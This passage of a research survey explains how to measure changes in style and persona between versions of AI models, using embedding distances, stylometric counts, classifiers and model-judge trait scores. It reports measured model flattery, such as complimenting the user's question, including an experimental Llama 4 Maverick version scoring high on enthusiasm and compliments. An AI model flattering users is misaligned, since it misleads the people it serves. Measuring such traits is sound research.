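*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) tested Wegmann and colleagues' encoder on 600 passages written by people. Each passage had two 500-word continuations, the real one and one by a model told to match the style. The encoder placed the real continuation closer to the original passage 82% of the time against GPT-4o and 81% against a Llama model. The texts were all about the same length, so length can't explain much of this result. But accuracy ranged from 55% on academic writing, barely better than guessing, to 100% on podcast transcripts. Two versions from one developer are probably harder to tell apart than a person and a model.

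The STEB results for detecting model-written text are less favorable to style encoders. DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with no style training, scored 36.0, ahead of StyleDistance at 30.1 and LUAR at 25 to 28. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's lead to its original training task, which included spotting words that another model had inserted into a text.

Style encoders can also do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Layered Insights* (2025), LUAR's retrieval score on Reddit posts was 0.45 when it was trained on Reddit and Amazon texts, but 0.13 when it was trained on Amazon texts and fan fiction. Chatbot answers with headings and bullet points look little like Reddit comments, so these encoders may not work as well on them.

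### How length gets into the embedding

Averaging token vectors makes a habit count for less in a longer response. A ten-token greeting is a fifth of a 50-token response but a fiftieth of a 500-token one. If the other token vectors stayed the same, adding the greeting would move the short response's embedding about ten times as far as the long one's.

An encoder's length limit can hide a habit completely. Some encoders read only the first 512 tokens, so an offer of further help at the end of a longer answer would not affect its embedding. Qiao and colleagues used a cutoff of 1,024 tokens, which hardly mattered because their median response had 74. Splitting the text into chunks and averaging their vectors avoids the problem, but the choice between cutting and chunking affects results. When Rivera Soto and colleagues compared style encoders on Dutch, Greek and Spanish texts, one encoder came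 first if they cut long texts off, and two others did best if they used chunks.

Long texts also tend to get similar embeddings, whatever they are about. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They then computed the average cosine similarity between comments at each length:

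| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE-base | 0.452 | 0.612 |

With DeBERTa, the average distance between comments fell by two thirds, from 0.096 to 0.032, although the authors and topics were the same. BGE was also affected, even though its developers trained it for sentence similarity. A third encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend. On Stack Exchange answers, BGE's similarities hardly changed with length, while mpnet's fell over the first 40 words, so correcting for length requires first measuring its effect on the texts in question.

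Researchers disagree about the cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) describes an earlier theory that the attention mechanism smooths out more detail as a text grows. The paper argues instead that the main cause is averaging over a text that changes subject, and that length itself matters less. If so, a version that adds tips and tangents would be affected more than one that explains a single point at length.

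Liu and Shu also show that text length can produce an apparent difference between groups. An earlier study by Liu had reported that conservative Reddit users, unlike liberal ones, began to sound more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and the random comments reproduced 81% of the reported difference between the groups.

Their comments were mostly unrelated to one another, so the effect on two answers to the same prompt may be smaller or larger. Length is still a clear risk for version comparisons, because updates often change how much a model writes. Energy distance does not remove this risk. If one version always writes 50 words and the other 500, the two sets of embeddings will probably differ even if the tone is identical. Verbosity can be part of a persona, but it is better to report it as a word count than to include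 it in a style distance, where it could be mistaken for warmth or formality.

### Checks on length and content

The simplest check on length is to recompute the distance using only response pairs of similar length, say within 10% of each other. Liu and Shu did something similar by sorting comments into five length bands, computing the similarity within each band and averaging the results. But if the newer version nearly always writes more, the matched pairs will come from unusual prompts.

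To estimate how much distance length alone would produce, researchers could sample many responses from the older version and select those about as long as the newer version's responses to the same prompts. They could then measure the distance between these selected responses and the older version's ordinary responses. If the two versions are not much farther apart than that, there is little evidence of any change besides length.

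Centering, a popular correction, can reverse which of two groups of texts appears more similar. It subtracts the average embedding of all texts from each text's embedding, and researchers often then rescale the results to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this on stories from an experiment in which writers who received an idea from an AI produced more similar stories than those who did not. After centering and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories appeared less similar to each other than the other stories did, with all three encoders. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling magnified the small differences between them.

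Researchers can check whether a distance measures style or content by rewriting one version's response in the other's style while keeping its content fixed. Version C's advice in B's style might read, "Ah, so close! Two feeds a day for a week will perk your starter up." This text should be near B's answer and far from C's under a style distance, and the reverse under a semantic distance. If a supposed style distance places it nearer to C's answer, it is mostly measuring content.

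In a related check, Wang and colleagues had a model paraphrase Reddit posts and tested whether an encoder could still find other posts by the same author. The score is 1 if the right author always ranks first and near 0 if the right author ranks far down. It fell from 0.263 to 0.026 for LUAR and from 0.043 to 0.026 for a general-purpose encoder. LUAR lost its whole advantage once the wording changed, which is good evidence that the advantage came from style.

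The check's reliability depends on the quality of the rewrites. In the French study, a classifier that identified the real author of 97% of genuine passages recognized the intended author in only 66% of the rewrites, and in 56% of those by GPT-4o. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes it as an open question whether style and content can be separated at all. A compliment, for example, is part of both a response's style and its content. The rewriting model may also add its own style. A sensible control is to have it paraphrase a response without changing the style and measure how far the embedding moves.

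### When the two distances disagree

Suppose versions A, B and C keep up the habits from the bread example over several hundred prompts, with responses of similar length. A researcher measures the average distances with a general-purpose encoder and with a style encoder, and also compares A with a second sample of its own responses. The numbers are invented:

| Comparison | Semantic distance | Style distance |
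|---|---|---|
| A with itself | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A with B | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| A with C | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The researcher would conclude from the semantic distance alone that replacing A with B changed almost nothing and that C was the big departure. The style distance supports the opposite conclusion, that B's manner is new while C's is still like A's. A user who complains that the model's character has changed is probably talking to B, while someone who relied on the old baking advice has more reason to complain about C.

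The 0.45 and the 0.60 come from different encoders, so it makes more sense to compare each with A's distance from itself on the same encoder. They are 4.5 and 4 times as large, which suggests that both changes are well above sampling noise. If both distances had risen for the same version, the researcher would not know whether its manner had changed along with its advice or whether the new advice alone had raised the style distance. The rewriting check could help distinguish these two cases.

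## Word counts, formatting and classifiers

Researchers can use stylometric counts to identify specific differences between two versions, such as more headings or fewer contractions in the newer one. They can also combine many counts into a single distance, or measure how accurately a classifier tells the two versions' responses apart.

### Burrows's Delta

The best-known measure from authorship studies is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. It uses the most common words in a collection of texts. Most of these are function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which writers need whatever their subject. For each word $i$, one takes its rate $f_i$ in a text, subtracts its mean rate $m_i$ across the collection, and divides by its standard deviation $s_i$, which measures how much the rate varies from text to text. The result is a z-score, and Delta is the mean absolute difference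 between two texts' z-scores over $n$ words:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A) - z_i(B)\right|, \qquad z_i = \frac{f_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

Suppose version A has z-scores of 0.5 for "you", −1.0 for "the" and 0.2 for "but", while version B has −0.5, 0.0 and 0.2. The absolute differences are 1, 1 and 0, so Delta is 2/3. Without the division by $s_i$, "the" would usually dominate Delta because it is so common.

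In an authorship study, the candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) applies this method to the novel, and *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* (2026) found that Luke was closer to Acts than to the other Gospels, four of Paul's letters or Revelation. The second study also recommends comparing texts of the same genre and leaving out names such as "Oliver", whose frequency depends on the story. *The Life of Lazarillo de Tormes and of His Machine Learning Adversities* (2016) notes that Delta has repeatedly outperformed attempted improvements, although it has little theoretical basis.

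*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Rudnicka applied Delta to ChatGPT and Gemini texts about diabetes. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a Delta of 0.92 from all the ChatGPT texts and 1.49 from the Gemini texts. As with embeddings, only the excess over a model's distance from itself is evidence of a difference. ChatGPT also tended to write "glucose" where Gemini tended to write "sugar". A strict rule against topic words would exclude both words, although the choice between them affects how formal an answer sounds.

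The means and standard deviations used in Delta should come from a reference collection of many samples, such as batches of responses from several models. If they came from only the two texts under comparison, every word with different rates would get z-scores of 1 and −1, however small the difference, and would add the same amount to Delta. Because Delta depends on the reference collection, values calculated with different collections are not comparable. Single responses are too short to use as samples, since the rate of "the" in a ten-word answer is mostly chance. Rudnicka and Juzek used samples of 10,000 words for their word-frequency analysis.

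### What researchers count in model responses

Model responses contain things that old novels and gospels do not, above all formatting. Each common type of count has its own weakness:

| Feature | Typical count | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | rate of "the" or "you" | list items often leave out articles |
| Sentence length | mean words per sentence | headings and unpunctuated list items |
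| Lexical diversity | different words divided by all words | falls as a text gets longer |
| Formatting | headings, lists, bold text | the kind of request |
| Emoji and punctuation | number per 1,000 words | several characters that look alike |

A single count can miss a change in manner, as the two egg answers show. The older answer has 10 words in one sentence and the newer one has 30 words in three, so the mean sentence length is 10 in both. Lexical diversity falls from 0.90 to 0.87, but only because the longer text has more chances to repeat words such as "a" and "it". The change in manner appears in other counts. The newer answer has two uses of "you" or "your", one exclamation mark and one question, and the older answer has none of these.

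In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested which of 14 features separate model-written texts from human ones across eight models and five kinds of writing. Only lexical diversity and entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its words, were consistently useful. The importance of the other features depended heavily on the model and the kind of writing. The same may well be true when comparing two versions of a model, so it makes sense to report the counts separately for stories, advice and factual questions.

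Counts can also help explain an embedding distance. *Creative Priming* (2026), a paper on training models to be more creative, measures how far training moves a model's responses in embedding space. To avoid rewarding mere changes of style, it also counts response length, sentence length, formatting and function words. DARLING, a rival method, lengthened responses, doubled the use of lists and shifted function words more than any other method. The paper concludes that much of DARLING's embedding shift was a change in style. This is plausible, though the function words are not fully independent evidence, since a model that writes more lists will probably use fewer articles such as "the".

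### Biber's dimensions

A long list of counts is hard to turn into a description of someone's manner. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber addressed this by looking for features that rise and fall together across many texts. Stories, for example, tend to have more past-tense verbs and more third-person pronouns than legal contracts. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements, to reduce 67 features to six dimensions.

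The first dimension runs from "involved" to "informational" text. Involved text resembles informal conversation, with many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs such as "believe". The second runs from narrative to non-narrative text, and the third from references that depend on the situation ("over there") to explicit ones. The fourth measures how openly a text tries to persuade, and the fifth how abstract it is. The sixth separates text that adds thoughts as it goes along from text that packs information together.

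Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to test how well 16 models imitate human styles. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and compared its continuation with the real one. For each dimension $d$, they divided the average difference by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts:

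$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\mathrm{SE}(I_d)}$$

This puts the dimensions on one scale and accounts for how human texts also change as they go on. On the first dimension, the second halves of the human texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first halves. But a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same stylistic shift would give about twice the score with four times as many texts. The scores can therefore be used to rank models on one collection, but not to compare results across collections of different sizes.

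The benchmark also reports a single number per model, the length of the vector formed by its six scores. This length measures distance from human writing, so two versions can have the same length without being alike. If one differs from human writing by 3 on only the first dimension and the other by 3 on only the second, both have a length of 3, but they are about 4.2 apart. To compare versions, one should subtract their scores on each dimension.

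Most models shifted the texts toward informational writing and explicit reference. Models from the same company usually did not group together, so the dimensions may miss habits that a developer's models share. Temperature had little effect in most cases, but the system prompt had a large one. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo was closer to GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to itself with a short prompt. A provider could therefore make the same model look like a new version to both users and researchers by rewriting its system prompt.

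The task was imitation, so the results do not describe the models' usual personas, but the dimensions would apply just as well to ordinary answers. A move from informational to involved would be a readable description of a version that had become chattier, but it could also mean that the version had started writing a different kind of text, such as instructions instead of short essays. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) similarly notes that differences in stylometric features generally reflect register, the kind of language a situation calls for.

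### Classifier accuracy as a distance

With equal numbers of responses from each version, a classifier that guesses is right half the time. Accuracy above that level has an exact connection to total variation distance. If the versions give response $x$ with probabilities $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P(x) - Q(x)\right|$$

It is 0 for identical versions and 1 for versions that never give the same response. The best possible classifier assigns each response to whichever version gives it more often, and its accuracy is

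$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}$$

Suppose version A opens 10% of its responses with a compliment, version B opens 60% that way, and they are otherwise the same. The total variation distance is 0.5. The best strategy is to guess B when a response opens with a compliment and A otherwise. This is right for 60% of B's responses and 90% of A's, or 75% overall, which matches the formula.

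Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* that any classifier gives a lower bound on the distance between two versions, because no classifier can beat the best possible one. The distance is at least twice the classifier's accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 85.5% implies a distance of at least about 0.71. An accuracy of 50% implies only that the distance is at least 0, so the versions may be the same or the classifier may be poor.

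The measured accuracy is an estimate. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the uncertainty due to a limited test set from the variation between training runs. With 2,000 test responses, the standard error from the test set is at most about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.022 on the distance. Training the classifier several times shows how much the accuracy varies between runs.

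Accuracy also depends on how much text the classifier is given at once. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 63% of single responses from each version. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 responses from one version will be right more than 99% of the time, even though the versions differ no more in manner than before. Accuracies from two studies are therefore comparable only if their classifiers were given similar amounts of text.

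### What classifiers pick up

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained an encoder-based classifier on 10,000 responses from each model. The classifier correctly identified which model had written a new response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

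Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, classification accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. For pairs of sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% (14 billion against 32 billion) to 85.5% (14 billion against 72 billion), which implies distances of at least 0.26 and 0.71. These results show that models with much of their training in common can still differ noticeably in their responses, but they don't measure how far apart successive versions are, because the four models are different sizes of one generation.

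To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the responses and trained it again. They did this for the five chat models and for four smaller open-weight "instruct" models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions:

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Without punctuation and formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% |
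| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarized | 58.1% | 57.5% |

Shuffling the words destroys the grammar, so the 88.9% shows that vocabulary alone is enough to identify a model most of the time. Formatting alone, with all other text replaced by "xxx", also identifies models much better than chance. Claude, for instance, gave many responses without bold text or headings, while the other chat models used them more often.

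The paraphrase result makes it harder to read classifier accuracy as persona distance. The classifier was still right 91.4% of the time after another model had reworded the text, so the original wording can't be essential. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in what they say. Some of that difference is arguably persona, such as a habit of adding background nobody asked for, but some may be differences in knowledge. The paraphrasing model may also have kept many of the original words. Summaries, which discard far more, were much harder to classify.

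Length explained little of the classifier's accuracy, which fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when Sun and colleagues told the four instruct models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words. An instruction to avoid formatting lowered it to 91.4%. When the same Llama model used different sampling methods to pick the next word, the classifier could tell two methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

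The classifiers were also 88% to 99% accurate on the instruct models when the training and test prompts came from different collections. The habits they detected were therefore fairly general, which is the least we should require before calling them part of a persona.

### Studies of successive versions

Rudnicka and Juzek come closest to a stylometric comparison of versions. Another team had prompted earlier models for texts on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation, and Rudnicka and Juzek gave the same prompts to 2026 models. Their data include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing the two Haiku models is cleaner because they belong to the same product line.

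The most striking change was in contractions such as "don't" and "it's". In texts on health misinformation, Claude Haiku's rate rose from 2,550 to 30,612 per million words. That is a rise from about one contraction to nine in a 300-word answer, and a regular user could plausibly notice the more casual tone. The GPT models' rate rose from 120 to 1,085 to 1,236, with nearly all of the increase coming before GPT-4o. Opening safety disclaimers became more common in the Claude line, reaching 46% of texts for Haiku 4.5, but fell to 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

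Contractions are harder to count than they seem because several characters can serve as apostrophes. Rudnicka and Juzek found eight, and their first search missed many contractions as a result. If a new version switched to curly apostrophes, a script that searches only for straight ones would undercount its contractions and make it look much more formal than the old version.

Rudnicka and Juzek also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which samples vary most, on the rates of the 150 most common words. The main direction separated older models from newer ones, regardless of developer, with GPT-3.5 at one end (10.79) and GPT-5.4 Mini at the other (−11.34). Older models used words like "individuals", "informed" and "promoting" more often, while newer models used more words like "because", "truth" and "not". They interpret this as a move from formal, cautious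 prose to more direct argument.

A check with an old Mistral model makes the gap more convincing. Two new runs were only 0.13 apart, though both were about 1.7 from the original 2024 run, perhaps because of software changes. Mistral Nemo, the only model in the 2026 group to fall on the older side, also fits the pattern because its developer released it in mid-2024.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models who had written a text, without giving them examples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. The clues included punctuation habits. GPT models drop the comma before "and" in a list, and Claude models put spaces around dashes. Rudnicka and Juzek's analysis used only common words, so it would miss such habits. A developer's models can therefore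 remain recognizable while their general style changes.

Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, but for 64% of texts by three older models. The first result does not mean that successive versions write alike, because a model can hardly name a version that it never encountered in training. A classifier trained on responses from both versions would have a much easier task.

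The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the distance between one pair of releases. Fable 5.2 attributed 89.3% of texts by Qwen3.6 27B to its developer, Alibaba, but only 1.3% of those by Qwen3.8 27B, a model of the same size released less than four months later. Labeling the texts attributed to Alibaba "older" and all others "newer" would have been right 94% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.88. The exact figure deserves little weight, because there were only 75 texts from each model and the rule was chosen after seeing the results, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

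The change from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 was similar, and there is some evidence about manner in this case. Fable 5.2 attributed 77% of K2.6's texts to Kimi's developer, Moonshot, but none of K3's. It and the two other strongest models in the test took nearly all of K3's texts for Claude's. All three mentioned the same dry wit in K3's texts as in Claude's, and mentioned it far less often in texts from earlier Kimi models.

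Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with Anthropic's reports that Moonshot used Claude's outputs for training. Sun and colleagues showed that such training can have this effect. After they trained a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

### From accuracy to persona

If an update adds "Hope this helps!" to the end of every response and changes nothing else, a classifier will soon tell the two versions apart every time, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The distance would also be 1 if the new version had become sarcastic in every response. Accuracy measures how reliably two versions differ, so a trivial difference and a dramatic one get the same score if both appear in every response.

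Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, notes that GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" nearly every time it analyzed political statements. A classifier trained on such analyses, mostly from four model families, scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The test statements were not in its training data, so it can't have succeeded by memorizing each model's view of particular claims. Dietrich doesn't show that the classifier relied on this phrase, but the phrase would have been enough to recognize most of GPT-5.2's analyses. The phrase reveals little about GPT-5.2's character beyond a certain caution, and it might never appear in other tasks, such as writing a recipe.

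Classifier accuracy can also understate a change in persona. If a new version insults the user in 2% of its responses and is otherwise unchanged, the total variation distance is 0.02 and the best possible accuracy is 51%. Most researchers would take that for a null result, even though users would say the model's character had changed.

Deleting a habit from all responses and retraining the classifier is one way to check whether that habit alone explains a high accuracy. If accuracy falls from 99% to 54%, the two versions differed in little else that the classifier could detect. If it stays at 98%, there are other differences, but they may be just as trivial. The deleted habit could still matter, because clues overlap. In the study by Sun and colleagues, classifiers reached high accuracy with either shuffled words or formatting alone. Researchers can therefore learn more by also training a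 separate classifier on each group of features.

### Scores that can be interpreted

A score is easier to interpret if it can be divided into recognizable parts. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) shows how to divide any Delta distance among individual words. In the three-word example, "you" and "the" each contribute half of the 0.67, and "but" contributes nothing. A change in "you" suggests that one version addresses the reader more, but a change in "the" could have almost any cause, so function words are more useful for detecting a difference than for explaining it.

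A simple classifier can also show which words and phrases distinguish the models. Sun and colleagues trained one on the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases, and it identified the right chat model 85.5% of the time. Those with the largest weights included "certainly" and "such as" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. The encoder-based classifier reached 95.1% on comparable text without punctuation or formatting, so word and phrase frequencies capture much of the difference between the models, but not all of it.

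However, a large weight doesn't always mean that a classifier depends on that feature. Shan and colleagues found that scrambling several features with large weights hardly affected accuracy. This can happen when features overlap, as word count and sentence count do, because the classifier can use one in place of the other.

The most useful counts for persona are of features a user could notice in a response: headings, bold text, emoji, contractions, disclaimers, opening compliments and closing questions. Biber's dimensions are a reasonable summary when there are too many counts to read one by one. A reader learns much more from a rise in contractions from 2.6 to 30.6 per 1,000 words than from a classifier accuracy of 97%. But counts work best for habits with a fixed form. A tactful answer and a tactless one can have the same sentence length, formatting and number of contractions.

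## Asking a model which version shows more of a trait

Tact is hard to measure by counting, but a model judge can read two responses and pick the more tactful one. Feedback Forensics, a toolkit by Findeis and colleagues, computes a strength score for each trait from such pairwise judgments.

### From verdicts to strength

The toolkit needs response pairs and a list of traits. Its standard list has 40 traits: 8 about format, 10 about tone, 10 about engagement and flattery, 6 about safety and 6 about reasoning. The traits come from research on models' quirks, online discussions and earlier automatic searches. No such list can be complete, so users can add their own traits or have the toolkit generate some.

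A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash in most of the experiments, then reads each pair. The researchers had compared its verdicts with those of two people. The judge sees the two responses as A and B, in random order, and answers "A", "B", "Both" or "None" for each trait. "None" means the trait doesn't apply to the pair, and "Both" is only for yes-or-no traits that both responses have. The instructions allow no other ties and tell the judge to vote even when it is unsure.

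Suppose the judge looks for the friendlier response in 500 pairs from an older and a newer version. It picks a side on 400 of them and names the newer version on 340. Relevance, the share of pairs on which the judge picks a side, is 400/500 = 0.80. Among those pairs, the newer version's share is 340/400 = 0.85. Strength is kappa times relevance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.70, \qquad \text{strength} = 0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.56$$

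Kappa here compares the judge's verdicts with a rule that always picks the newer version. The usual estimate of chance agreement doesn't work with such a rule. Suppose the newer version's response is always second in the data file and the judge picks it 85% of the time. The rule picks the second response 100% of the time, so the estimated chance agreement is 1 × 0.85 + 0 × 0.15 = 0.85. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0, and the same happens however lopsided the verdicts are. When Findeis and colleagues tried the usual formula on ten models and 40 traits, kappa was zero or undefined in all 400 cases. They therefore fix chance agreement at one half, which is the right value here because a judge that guessed would pick the newer version half the time when the order is random.

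Fixing it also makes the score much simpler. If the newer version wins $W$ pairs and loses $L$ out of $N$, then

$$\text{strength} = \left(\frac{2W}{W+L} - 1\right) \times \frac{W+L}{N} = \frac{W - L}{N}$$

Strength is wins minus losses, divided by the total number of prompts. In the example, it is (340 − 60)/500 = 0.56. VibeCheck uses the same arithmetic for its scores.

Two identical versions would win about equally often, so their expected strength is zero. An embedding distance needs a correction for within-version spread before its expected value is also zero for identical versions. Some random error remains, and in the example the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.62. To limit false alarms across 40 traits, Findeis and colleagues divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests.

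### Consistency and size

Like classifier accuracy, strength measures how consistently two versions differ, not how much. For "is more verbose", strength is 1 whether an update adds one sentence to every answer or triples every answer's length, if the judge notices each time. The rule against ties makes this worse because a tiny difference counts as a full vote. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, the judge named one response as more verbose 96% of the time.

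A large change on a few prompts has the opposite problem. If a new version starts insulting users in 2% of its responses, the strength for "is more offensive" is only 0.02, although kappa is 1. Findeis and colleagues got a similar result when they ran the calculation on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, with the response people preferred in place of the newer version's. "Is more offensive" had the highest kappa of all 40 traits, 0.74, but it applied to just 70 of 10,000 pairs, so its strength was 0.005. They weight by relevance because common traits are more informative about a dataset for most users. A developer checking an update for unexpected problems might well prefer to see kappa and relevance separately.

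The same strength can also come from quite different sets of verdicts:

| Wins | Losses | No side picked | Relevance | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 0 | 220 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 340 | 60 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 390 | 110 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The newer version is never less friendly than the older one in the first row, but it is less friendly on 22% of the prompts in the last row. A user who mostly sends prompts like those would disagree with the overall score.

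### Results for successive versions

Findeis and colleagues compared ten ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on 500 prompts. A positive score means that the model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o did. The ChatGPT models changed the most:

| Trait | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-5.1-Chat | GPT-5.3-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| more verbose | 0.23 | −0.85 | −0.58 |
| more concise | −0.17 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
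| more structured formatting | 0.42 | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| friendlier tone | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.14 |

GPT-5-Chat was somewhat wordier than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1-Chat was far terser. If the judge picked a side on every pair, a strength of −0.85 means GPT-5.1-Chat gave the less verbose response on 92.5% of the prompts. A second judge, added to test for family bias, gave 0.22, −0.85 and −0.68 for verbosity, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

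The Claude models changed more gradually. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, the strength for bold and italic text rose from −0.42 to 0.11, 0.32 and 0.34. The strength for closing with a follow-up question rose from −0.03 to 0.23. Most of that rise came at the last step, which isn't a clean comparison of versions because it also switches from Sonnet to Opus.

Gemini's main change was a drop in flattery. The strength for complimenting the user's question fell from 0.55 in Gemini 2.5 Pro to −0.03 in Gemini 3 Pro, and was 0.03 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Friendliness fell similarly, from 0.48 to −0.10 and then 0.04, while the use of bold and italics stayed near 0.7 in all three versions.

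Findeis and colleagues compared the stability of the three families by taking the gap between each family's highest and lowest strength on every trait and averaging the gaps over all 40 traits. The average gap was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. They left out GPT-4o because it is older than the other models. The remaining ChatGPT models were released closer together than the models in the other two families, which makes their instability more striking. Claude also had more chances to produce a large gap, because it had four models and ChatGPT had three.

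These values depend on the judge as well as on the models. In a smaller run with 333 prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPT-5.3-Chat's strength was −0.26 instead of −0.58 for verbosity, and −0.07 instead of −0.43 for bold and italics. Random mistakes by the judge would shrink strengths in this way. If the judge picks the wrong side 10% of the time, a tenth of wins become losses and vice versa, so the strength shrinks by a fifth. But Claude Opus 4.7's strength for verbosity rose from 0.09 to 0.24, so random mistakes can't be the whole explanation. The three latest models kept the same order on verbosity. It seems safe to compare the order of models across judges when the gaps are large, but not the strengths themselves.

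The wording of a trait also affects the result. Findeis and colleagues ran Feedback Forensics and VibeCheck on ten of their own traits, using the same judge model, to score which traits human experts preferred in 1,000 pairs. Feedback Forensics gave verbosity a strength of 0.23, while VibeCheck gave it zero. The tools agreed on the direction of the other traits except conciseness. VibeCheck describes both ends of each trait to the judge, whereas Feedback Forensics gives only a short phrase. The judge may therefore have read "verbose" as long in one case and as padded in the other.

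The most dramatic result comes from comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released the model in April 2025, and around the same time Chatbot Arena hosted an experimental version under nearly the same name. Some users reported that the two behaved differently. Chatbot Arena later published the experimental version's responses, and Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version. Compared with the public version, the experimental version had strengths of 0.97 for verbosity, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for complimenting the user.

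A strength of 0.97 means that the experimental version was wordier on at least 97% of the prompts. It could have written 10% more each time or ten times as much, and a word count would show how much more. The researchers could no longer prompt the experimental version, so the case also shows that this method can compare a retired version with its successor if someone kept the retired version's responses.

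### Comparisons through a common reference

All the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scores above are relative to GPT-4o. It is tempting to subtract one from another to find out how two successive versions differ, but the result can even have the wrong sign. Suppose two versions and a reference model answer ten prompts with these word counts:

| Prompts | Older version | Newer version | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
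| 1 to 4 | 101 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 and 6 | 101 | 99 | 100 |
| 7 to 10 | 10 | 99 | 100 |

The older version is wordier than the reference on six of the ten prompts and terser on four, a strength of 0.2. The newer version is wordier than the reference on four and terser on six, a strength of −0.2. Subtracting these strengths makes the newer version seem less verbose by 0.4. But when the two versions are compared directly, the newer one is wordier on eight of the ten prompts, a strength of 0.6 in the other direction.

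A large enough gap between two models' scores against GPT-4o guarantees which of the two is wordier in a direct comparison, if the judge picks a side on every pair and is consistent, so that a response wordier than GPT-4o's is also wordier than any response terser than GPT-4o's. GPT-5-Chat, at 0.23, was then wordier than GPT-4o on 61.5% of the prompts, and GPT-5.1-Chat, at −0.85, was terser than GPT-4o on 92.5%. Both must be true on at least 54% of the prompts, and on those GPT-5-Chat was wordier than GPT-5.1-Chat. Even if GPT-5-Chat was terser on the other 46%, its direct strength would be 54% − 46%, or 0.08, and the real figure is surely much higher. In general, the direct strength is at least the gap minus 1, so a gap below 1, such as the 0.27 between GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat, doesn't guarantee the direction.

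A common reference can also hide a difference completely. If the reference writes 100 words, one version 200 and the next 400, both versions have a strength of 1. Scores near zero can hide differences too. The latest ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models all scored between −0.01 and 0.03 on compliments, and Findeis and colleagues describe this as convergence. The models may compliment users about as often as GPT-4o does, but they may do it on different prompts.

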